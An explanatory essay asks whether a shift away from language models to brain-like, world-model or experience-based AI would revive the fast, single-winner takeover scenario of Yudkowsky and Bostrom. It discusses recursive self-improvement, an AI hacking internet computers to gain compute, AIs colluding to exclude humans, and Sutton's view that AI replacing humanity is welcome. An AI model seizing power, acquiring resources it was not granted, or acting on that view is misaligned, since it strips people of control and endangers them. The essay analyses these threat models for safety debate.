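# Whether a paradigm shift after language models would revive fast, unipolar, alien-goal AI scenarios

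## The older takeover scenario and how language models weakened it

In the classic artificial intelligence (AI) takeover scenario, nicknamed "foom" or "hard takeoff", an AI takes control of the world from humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued for it on blogs in the 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). The scenario begins when a small team builds a system that runs on modest hardware and at first looks unimpressive. Within days, weeks or perhaps months, it becomes a superintelligence, an AI that reasons much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. It then overpowers everyone else and uses the world for goals that take no account of human welfare.

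Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, still holds most of this view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he reports that his colleagues now mostly regard it as wildly improbable or already refuted. The rise of language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, changed their minds.

### How the scenario runs

The classic takeover scenario depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites the methods by which it thinks and so becomes better at rewriting them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, explained this with a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum each year, so the total she has received grows linearly, as y = m·t. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns in proportion to what she already holds, dy/dt = m·y, so her wealth grows exponentially. Human scientists improve their tools and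 knowledge while their brains stay the same, but an AI that improved its own thinking would also get better at making further improvements, so its gains would compound like reinvested interest.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve such an equation for a real AI, but he made the qualitative claim that a closed loop should either fizzle or explode. Similarly, a pile of uranium does nothing dramatic when each neutron releases 0.9994 others on average, but runs away at 1.0006. His example of fizzling was EURISKO, an early program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few improvements and then stalled.

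Spare hardware would add to the speed. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written the next day, describes an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then breaks into the poorly defended computers on the internet and gains many times the computing power. Yudkowsky also suspected that a well-designed program on a midsize cluster could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. The economist Robin Hanson, the main critic of these posts, described the same scenario in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). In it, one AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find one big software innovation.

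Bostrom defined the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, reports that he distinguished three speeds of "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human usefulness to superintelligence: slow, over decades or centuries; moderate, over months or years; and fast, over minutes to days. He argued that speed would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or absorb all competitors at will. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that speed is Bostrom's main reason for expecting a single winner, because nobody else would have time to respond to a takeoff of days or hours.

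Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the winner could have almost any goal, because a system's cognitive abilities do not determine its final goals, according to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university outline of the book's central argument. Yudkowsky told a more specific story in another post of December 2008. In it, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that alters itself haphazardly, and its values drift. Eventually it becomes clever enough to improve itself without further drift, and it permanently keeps whatever values it has at that moment.

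### Three claims that can come apart

The scenario combines three claims. The takeoff is fast, lasting months or less. The outcome is unipolar, meaning that one AI system, or one group controlling it, ends up far stronger than all others combined. The winner has alien goals, which do not derive from human motives and give no intrinsic weight to human welfare. People often accept or reject the three claims together, though each can be true while the other two are false.

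In a closing post of the same 2008 debate, Hanson asked readers to imagine a large community of AI developers who follow common standards, share most of what their systems know, and sell to real customers. The whole AI sector might then grow very quickly without any one project leaving the rest behind. He expected developers to keep their systems cooperative through direct control, property rights or the systems' own values, so his scenario doesn't require alien goals either.

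A unipolar outcome could come about without a sudden jump or a machine with alien goals. A company with 1 percent of the world economy that grew by 15 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent would be as large as everyone else combined after about 42 years, and nine times as large 20 years later. This could happen even if its machines did exactly what its human owners asked, though governments would probably step in long before then. In the reading group discussion *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one participant made a similar point about a project that captures value faster than the world economy creates it.

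Alien goals can also arrive slowly and in many machines at once. Replying to Hanson's post, Yudkowsky argued that it is easier to show that AIs would not pull ahead of one another than that AIs as a group would not pull ahead of people. If none of them cared about humans, he said, they would all gain by agreeing to cut humans, who would be slow and defenceless, out of the system. Hanson answered that AIs would depend on the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be hard to exterminate humans while preserving those institutions. Byrnes mentions an even slower scenario, in which AIs manoeuvre into power but people keep building chips and robots for a few decades before going extinct.

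The claims about speed and a single dominant AI can also hold without the claim about alien goals. Yudkowsky himself hoped for a "Friendly" AI that would rise just as fast and be just as dominant, but whose builders had ensured in advance that it had good values.

The arguments for these claims depend on each other more than the claims themselves do. In the discussion KatjaGrace hosted, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual course, agreed that a very fast change in capabilities could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. So evidence against a fast takeoff also removes much of the case for a single winner, but it doesn't affect the case for alien goals.

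### How a language model is made

To build a language model, developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that are initially set at random. They gather an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet and books, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The developers' program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next.

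If the text reads "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is −ln 0.25, about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69, and at 0.99 only 0.01. The program calculates which small change to each adjustable number would have lowered the penalty, makes those changes, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To keep lowering its penalty on such varied text, the network must learn grammar, facts, some arithmetic, and a good sense of what a lawyer or an angry customer is likely to say next. This stage, pretraining, is a form of imitation learning because the system learns to produce what humans produced in the same context.

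The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example conversations with good replies written by people. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens or weakens behaviour according to a numerical reward. In one common version, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. In a later version, developers set problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics exercises or programs that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed.

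The last kind of training lets a model discover methods that no human text contains. Current language models are thus partly a product of trial and error. Byrnes nonetheless maintains that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, and that imitation gives them a quick start but naturally limits them to what people already know.

### Why the scenario lost ground

Language models improved in steps that everyone could watch. Byrnes dates the first ones to 2018 and GPT-4 to 2023, and five years is quick for a technology but much slower than a sudden leap by a hidden project. Companies sold each generation to the public, so rivals, governments and critics could examine a weaker system before a stronger one appeared. Christiano had predicted gradual progress of this kind, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That acceleration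 hasn't happened yet, but the visible steps fit his prediction better than a scenario in which a system goes from unnoticed to all-powerful.

This evidence is more relevant to how the takeover scenario begins than to how it ends. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress, a jump to a new pattern of growth, from progress that is merely very fast, and a smooth curve can still become extremely steep. Even in 2008, Yudkowsky thought it might take "some number of years" to push an AI to the critical point. Some people who expect language models to reach superintelligence also expect the world to change radically within months. Byrnes cites the group behind the forecast *AI 2027* as an example. Unlike his scenario, theirs relies on an immense amount of automated research.

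The second reason is the money and hardware that training requires. Training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch that Byrnes cites. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a thousand processors. At a generous hundred billion operations per second each, they would need more than 6,000 years for that training run. (The comparison is a little unfair to him, because running a finished model takes far less computation and he was writing about how fast a program could think.) Only a handful of firms could pay for training on this scale, and none got far ahead of the others. Christiano has counted it against Yudkowsky's judgement that he once expected superintelligence to come from a small group rather than a large industry. The expense rules out an unknown small team, but one of the large firms could still pull away from the others.

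The third reason is that language models behave differently from the AI in older warnings, which often carried out an instruction to the letter with disastrous results, like the genie in a folk tale. Language models usually understand what a person means because they learned from billions of examples of human communication. Byrnes complains that people now use the literal genie to mock those who warned about it. The mockery doesn't refute the warning, since a system can understand what people want without caring about it, and reinforcement learning may push a model away from the human patterns it learned. But a model trained first on human writing starts much closer to human motives than the AI Yudkowsky described.

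The researcher Richard Ngo drew a related lesson from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. In a September 2021 dialogue, he and Yudkowsky discussed whether a system can be very intelligent yet do little to pursue goals of its own. Ngo took GPT-3 as some evidence that it can, since the model could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing any goal. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was mostly a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and doubted that adding more layers to the same design would produce true general intelligence.

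The two agreed on another point, which went in Yudkowsky's favour. Hanson had expected that AI would need separate training for each domain, with little carrying over. GPT-3 had a simple design, and its training carried over between domains even more than Yudkowsky had argued. The older scenario needs, among other things, a simple, general method that works across domains, so language models have strengthened that part of it while weakening the scenario as a whole.

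### The question that remains

All three reasons depend on how language models happen to work. Language models become useful early because they gain much of human competence at the outset by imitation. They need vast computing power because they are large networks trained on huge amounts of text. They behave in recognisably human ways because people wrote that text. If the next large step in AI comes from some other kind of system, do all three reasons lapse together?

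Ngo said in 2021 that he would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had been unable to get language models to reason without first training them by reinforcement learning to act in complex environments. Byrnes thinks that scenario is still ahead. He expects a different kind of AI, one that learns as the brain does, to need very little computing power and to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two years.

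A long comment on Byrnes's essay argues that a new method would not reset everything. The commenter expects the method to appear first in weak and inefficient versions, which developers would run on very large clusters and combine with language models. He also notes that practically any method can mix imitation with reinforcement learning. If he is right, each of the three reasons could still partly hold after a real change of method.

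Even if a paradigm shift removed every objection that language models supplied, the scenario would only return to where it stood in 2008, when Hanson already disputed it on grounds unrelated to language models. The arguments for speed, a single winner and alien goals would still have to be convincing on their own.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), safety and governance think of language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them, when asked directly, grant that the methods might change in important ways before then, but answer every other question about the future as if no such change were coming. The percentage is his impression, and he cites no survey for it. As a small test, he opened the Alignment Forum, a website for research in the field,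 and scrolled through twenty posts before he found one that neither dealt with today's language models nor assumed that they would grow into superintelligence.

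## What would count as a new paradigm, and which ones are proposed

Researchers use "paradigm shift" for changes of very different sizes, from a chatbot that learns from last month's work to a system that never uses human text. The three reasons for doubting the older scenario all depend on how much language models draw from human text, so a good way to measure a proposed shift is to ask how much of the new system's ability would still come from human text.

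### Three sizes of change

The smallest change is an addition to an existing language model. The most discussed example is continual learning, which means lasting learning from experience during use. Today's models can write and reread notes, but their adjustable numbers stay fixed once training ends, so a model that handled a thousand insurance claims last month is no more practised this month. To change this, developers would have to keep updating these numbers during use without new lessons overwriting old ones, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Such a model would be far more useful at work, though most of what it knew when first deployed would still have come from human writing.

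With a new architecture, developers replace the network or change what it predicts, but they still train the system at scale on material that people produced. The new system might plan better or need less hardware, but its knowledge would still come from people.

The largest change is an experience learner, a system that learns from reward and its own experience, without imitating people. The clearest existing example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. An earlier version had studied records of human games before it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero received only the rules, began with random moves, and adjusted its network according to who won. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of games in a few days,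 and nobody has a comparable simulator for a task like running a hospital.

Developers can mix these, so the sizes are better understood as regions on a scale. Two past shifts help show where the boundaries fall.

### Transformers and reasoning models

Before 2017, most systems for processing language were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running summary, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the new word and h_{t−1} is the previous summary. The 500th summary requires the 499th, so engineers could not spread the work on one long passage across many processors. Information from the opening sentence also had to survive hundreds of updates to be used at the end of the passage.

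In 2017, eight researchers, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, which dropped the running summary. For each word, the transformer scores how relevant every earlier word is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information attached to those words. When it reaches "burst" in "The dog chased the ball until it burst", it might give "ball" a weight of 0.7 and "dog" a weight of 0.1. During training, the network can process each word without first finishing the one before it, so chips can process a whole passage at once.

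The transformer was a new architecture and little else. Language models still learned by predicting human writing, so the source of their abilities hardly changed. Its results still made it the most important step of the decade, because developers could now train far larger networks on far more text. A paradigm shift can therefore greatly speed up the field while its systems still get their abilities from human writing.

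Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, keep the transformer and the pretraining but add a stage that rewards the model for long written chains of thought ending in a correct answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a reasoning model that got no examples of human reasoning at this stage. The researchers rewarded it for right answers, and it learned to write longer solutions and check its own work. They started, however, with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. Reasoning models are therefore an addition to language models, but one that moved part of the system's ability from imitation to trial and error.

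The size of that part is disputed. Byrnes thinks it is small. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, suggested in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He cited posts on Twitter. Computing power is also a poor measure of what a model gains, since by his own account each long attempt yields relatively little learning. But if the share keeps rising, developers could build something close to an experience learner through a series of additions, without any single release looking like a paradigm shift.

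### A family tree of AI methods

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers another way to measure the size of a shift. He arranges AI methods in a family tree and asks how recent the last common ancestor of language models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities, would be. His landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chains of thought in 2024.

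Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, would replace the transformer but keep deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects that deep learning will have to be combined with other methods. Critics of language models therefore disagree about how much of the current approach the field has to replace.

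Alexander then uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again, to estimate how long the next branch will take. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects a successor of equal importance in about nine more years, with a 25 percent chance of one within three. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so he expects its successor in about sixteen more years, with a 25 percent chance of one within five.

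The arithmetic is correct if the present is a random moment in the interval between the transformer and its successor. The fraction of the interval that has already passed, 9/(9 + t) if t more years remain, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the probability of waiting longer than t years is 9/(9 + t). This is 50 percent at nine years and 75 percent at three, which leaves a 25 percent chance that the successor arrives within three years. With sixteen in place of nine, the 25 percent point falls at five years and four months. The formula also gives a 25 percent chance that the transformer's successor is more than 27 years away, which Alexander leaves out.

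The rule is weak for forecasting because its only evidence is a starting date, which the forecaster chooses. Counting from the reasoning models of 2024 gives a 25 percent chance of a successor within eight months, while counting from the layered networks of 1967 gives the same chance within about twenty years. The critics disagree about which date to use, so the rule can't settle their dispute. It would also have done badly at some important moments, such as 2009. Counting from 1967, it would have put the chance of a breakthrough within a year at about 2 percent, and by Alexander's dating deep learning arrived in 2010.

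Alexander calls the estimate a useful upper bound because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI systems will soon help them. Lindy's law doesn't itself imply an upper bound, so those claims need their own evidence. The next branch may also not lead to AGI, or AGI may require two new branches.

The post works better as a reply to people who say that a missing paradigm puts AGI safely out of reach. Researchers who believe something is missing do not give very long timelines. Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it may come sooner or later.

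### Predicting the world instead of text

LeCun left Meta after twelve years to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. On 16 September he said at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, that this kind of technology is not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

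LeCun thinks language models don't properly understand the physical world because text records only a small part of it. In support, he calculates that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the largest language model has read, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet amounts to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, which is somewhat under 100 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes.

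The comparison counts bytes, and much of what the eye takes in is repetitive. A child staring at a wall for an hour receives 7 gigabytes and learns little. Children born blind grow up with normal intelligence on much less data. So the calculation shows that text is a small part of human experience, but it doesn't show that language models need visual data.

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It centres on a world model, a network that predicts what would happen after each possible action. A separate cost module scores the predicted outcomes, partly by hard-wired rules comparable to pain or hunger and partly by a learned estimate of future costs. The system would search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, whereas a language model picks its next word based on what people tend to write in that context.

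The phrase "world model" has become vague, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a program that only maps situations to actions can count as containing one. Studies disagree on whether language models already have world models, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). LeCun makes the stronger claim that language models lack them in principle.

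LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A video generator predicts the next image pixel by pixel. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, summarises LeCun's argument that this wastes capacity on details that don't matter for planning. A JEPA has an encoder that turns each image into a list of numbers, z, and a predictor F that takes the current list and an action and predicts the next list. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one, ‖F(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖². An encoder that turned every image into the same list would make this distance zero and learn nothing, so developers add a second penalty that keeps the lists spread out.

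Working with short lists saves a lot of computation. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, a model of this kind, plans one action in about 16 seconds, while planning by generating pixels takes about 4 minutes under comparable conditions, according to the review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

The most recent results from LeCun's company are in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which stacks several JEPAs so that each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below it. The top level plans a rough route, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the levels underneath. In one simulated test, where a four-legged robot had to cross a maze using camera images, a single-level model succeeded in 18 percent of attempts and a three-level model in 73 percent, while using less computation for planning. The higher levels kept the robot's place in the maze and dropped the fast, hard-to-predict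 positions of its legs, though nobody had specified which of these mattered.

The gains were uneven. A fourth level lowered the maze score to 63 percent. Three levels did poorly on a task of pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to train them. The basic method failed completely on videos of real robots in varying rooms, because the encoder learned to recognise the room, which is easy to predict, and ignored the robot. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty that made the network work out which action linked one state to the next. They compared its planned arm movements with those of a human operator, but no physical robot carried out the plans. This is careful work on small problems, far from a system that could run a business or do research.

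*Counterfactual World Models* (Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku, 2026) identifies a limit of world models. Suppose a boat's model predicts it will end up 10 metres east, but a hidden current leaves it at 7. The paper proves that no world model trained only on what actually happened can work out by itself where the boat would have been if the pilot had steered differently, however much data it has. Its solution is to add the difference between the model's two predictions to the observed outcome. If the model predicts 4 metres east for the other course, the boat would have ended up 7 + (4 − 10) = 1 metre east, because the same current would have pushed it back by 3 metres.

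In four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation the model explained from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent without retraining. The paper was posted on 18 November 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), has not yet passed peer review. The correction can fail when a disturbance changes the strength of the action, such as a fault that halves the engine's power.

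LeCun's proposal falls between a new architecture and an experience learner. A JEPA learns to predict what happens next rather than what a person would do. Zhang and colleagues train theirs without reward, and the user supplies a goal as a picture of the desired result. LeCun's full 2022 design is closer to an experience learner because it has built-in cost functions that the system acts to reduce. Zhang and colleagues also hope to connect the upper levels of their model to language so that people can state goals in words, which could make it a hybrid.

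### Learning more from less

Sutskever attributes the weaknesses of language models more to how they learn than to the data they receive. He agrees with LeCun that people are better learners, but he interprets the evidence in nearly the opposite way. He told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less, yet knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that AI systems make. He also recalls that at five he could recognise cars as well as driving requires, although children that age spend most of their time at home and see little variety.

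He thinks language models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that they are worse at applying what they learned to new situations. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He thinks the second will probably have the better career, and that language models resemble the first. He suspects that companies make this worse when they design training exercises that resemble the tests they want to score well on. He described a model from late 2025 that introduced a second bug while fixing the first, then brought back the first while fixing the second.

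People may learn more quickly and reliably than models because evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. If people still learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, the human brain probably has a better general method of learning. The argument leaves out abilities that evolved for other purposes but also help with mathematics, such as a sense of space or skill with language.

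Part of that better method may be a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before the final result is known. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before its answer is graded, and the grade applies equally to every step. Suppose a model is working on a proof and its value function estimates a 0.6 chance of success. After 1,000 steps along one path, the estimate has fallen to 0.1. Training can then penalize the choice of that path by the difference, −0.5, without waiting for the end. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake before the game is over.

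Sutskever thinks human emotions may do this job. He recalls a man who lost his emotions to brain damage but could still speak and solve puzzles. The man took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

Patel objected that a value function might be hard to learn for long tasks such as programming, where someone may try a bad idea, go back and then succeed. Sutskever answered that the objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He conceded that a value function only makes learning faster, and that anything it achieves is possible without one. It would not fix his main complaint, poor generalisation. He says he has ideas about the underlying principle but will not discuss them publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether his proposal is an addition to language models or a replacement for them. Three days after the interview appeared, he clarified that scaling up current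 methods will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, had made a similar complaint in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his measure divides the difficulty of the new situations a system can handle by the knowledge and experience it needed to handle them. If two programs play chess equally well, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

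To measure this, Chollet designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

Chollet proposes to fix this with program synthesis, in which the system writes a short program for each new problem and checks whether it reproduces the examples. A correct program applies exactly to new cases. With 100 basic operations, there are ten billion (100⁵) possible five-step programs, so he would train a neural network to guess which ones look promising, as an experienced programmer does, and use ordinary computation to check them exactly.

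In this new architecture, the network's intuition could come from human examples, but the solution to each problem would come from search. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on Chollet's puzzles in December 2024, he called it a real breakthrough and guessed that it was searching through possible chains of thought, which act like programs written in ordinary language. If he is right, developers reached part of his new paradigm by adding search to a language model.

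### Learning from reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work at DeepMind, propose a larger break. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI has nearly used up the high-quality human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that a system that learns from human data can't easily go beyond it. They want agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience over months or years, as animals do, instead of starting afresh in each conversation.

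The reward in such a system would come from measured results in the world. A fitness assistant might earn its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. Chatbots, by contrast, are trained on the scores of human raters, who might judge a cake recipe without anyone baking it. Silver and Sutton think this limits how capable the system can become, because it never gets credit for an idea that is better than the rater can recognise.

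Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by trial and error, with a computer program checking each one. But AlphaProof also included a language model pretrained on human text, so their best evidence comes from a hybrid. AlphaGo Zero used no human data, but it only learned to play Go.

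Speaking for himself in a September 2025 podcast interview, Sutton went further. He said that language models learn to predict what a person would say and never learn to predict what will happen. He argued that because they have no goal in the world, they have no way to learn whether a statement was right. This fits a model that has only been pretrained, but it fits a reasoning model less well, because a reasoning model also learns from results that don't come from a person, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof passes a checker.

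Byrnes also proposes an experience learner, but he bases it on the brain. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that people run a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for computers. This system learns a world model, uses it to imagine the results of possible plans, and picks the plan that its value function rates highest. Rewards then correct the value function. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero works in a similar but simpler way. Byrnes points out that MuZero would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero.

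In Byrnes's account, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward function. They make pain bad and food good for a hungry person, and he thinks they are also the ultimate source of compassion and the desire for justice. A programmer who built a brain-like AGI would therefore have to decide what its reward function should be.

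Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes lists several who accept the idea and others who reject it, with the evolutionary psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum among the critics. If evolution built a lot of specific knowledge into the cortex, as the critics believe, developers who copied only its learning method would get a much weaker system than Byrnes expects.

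He thinks that language models can't work things out and carry long projects through without help. His test is to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. People invented language, science and a world economy from nothing, and he doubts that billions of language models could do the same in thousands of years. He offers no experiment to test that last claim, and it's hard to see how anyone could run one.

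A brain-like AGI would still read books and watch people, but Byrnes distinguishes this from imitation learning. A language model trained on many polite letters starts writing polite letters, whereas a person who reads them learns how polite people write and imitates them only if he wants to. Byrnes's system would learn from people as that person does, so human data could fill its world model without giving it human motives.

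### Where the critics disagree

These proposals partly conflict, though they are often grouped together as evidence that language models are a dead end. If LeCun is right, a system needs richer data, and video should help a great deal, but if Sutskever is right, more data of any kind won't fix the underlying problem. Sutton and Byrnes think that a learner needs a reward, while LeCun's company has trained its latest world models without one. Sutskever has suggested that the safest answer might be to avoid building a reinforcement learning agent "in the usual sense".

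They also disagree about how much existing technology will survive. Sutton sees language models as a poor starting point, but Chollet found some of what he wanted in o3. Sutskever would keep deep learning and perhaps reinforcement learning, but he has questioned whether pretraining should keep its present role. A new method that satisfied one of these critics could still lack what the others consider essential.

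Only some of them expect the new system to be dangerous. Byrnes expects an AGI with the wrong reward function to be callously indifferent to human welfare, and says nobody knows what the right one would be. Sutskever told Patel that the whole problem with AGI is its power, and that he would like some cap on the most powerful systems. LeCun dismisses such fears. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he accused Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, of hyping the dangers in order to outlaw open models. But LeCun also holds that only an AI smarter than people could cause the harms Amodei describes, and the journalist at Alliancy observed that the world models LeCun wants to build would then be the ones to worry about.

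Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is implausible because intelligence depends on its surroundings and can't grow without limit inside one machine. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in. Sutton has also said that AI will eventually succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should welcome this. Of these, the AI he describes is closest to the one Byrnes fears.

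## Whether scaling has stalled

The critics of language models all think the models lack something, and people often summarize this view as a forecast that the models will "plateau". The word can mean three things. Progress might halt, so that new models are hardly better than old ones however much developers spend. Progress might continue, but language models might never acquire some ability that people have. Or another method might overtake language models while they are still improving, as jets overtook propeller aircraft that were still getting faster.

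The fast takeover scenario doesn't require language model scaling to stall. A new kind of AI could suddenly appear and surpass everything else while language models were still improving quickly, so rising benchmark scores don't refute Byrnes or Sutton. That progress could still undercut their arguments if language models reached superintelligence before anyone invented the alternative.

Hardly any of the critics predict a halt. Marcus came closest, with a 2022 essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. LeCun and Byrnes predict a permanent gap in what language models can do, and Sutskever leans the same way when he says that something important will still be missing. Chollet once predicted such a gap too. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls a podcast in which Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI but allowed that they could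 become more powerful and useful. Silver and Sutton mostly argue that agents learning from experience will overtake systems that learn from human data. Byrnes also expects another method to overtake language models, and he expects it to have the ability they lack.

### The record since 2024

A halt looked most likely in the winter of 2024–25. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and leaks suggested that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all having the same trouble, according to *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an article from the European think tank CFG. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Two weeks later, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark. He said he wouldn't be surprised if language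 models outdid experts at most paid mental work within three to five years, or if they had only become somewhat better and cheaper.

Benchmark scores since then don't fit the claim that progress has halted. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the best score among models without a reasoning stage rose by about 6 points a year. Since September 2024, the best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch's calculation from data up to September 2026.

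The same data explain why GPT-4.5 was such a disappointment. It scored 137.6, about two points above the trend line for models of its kind, but o1 had already reached 142.7 two months earlier by a different method.

Progress has had pauses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model released between mid-June and mid-August beat it. By August the trend line was two points above that score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, then scored 167, according to Epoch's page on the model, putting the frontier slightly above the line again.

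Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the acceleration was real on four measures of ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and tested how well each one predicted the following months. On three of the measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

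The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in those fields, so developers can reward correct ones automatically. Epoch warns that abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as fast, so the index may overstate general progress.

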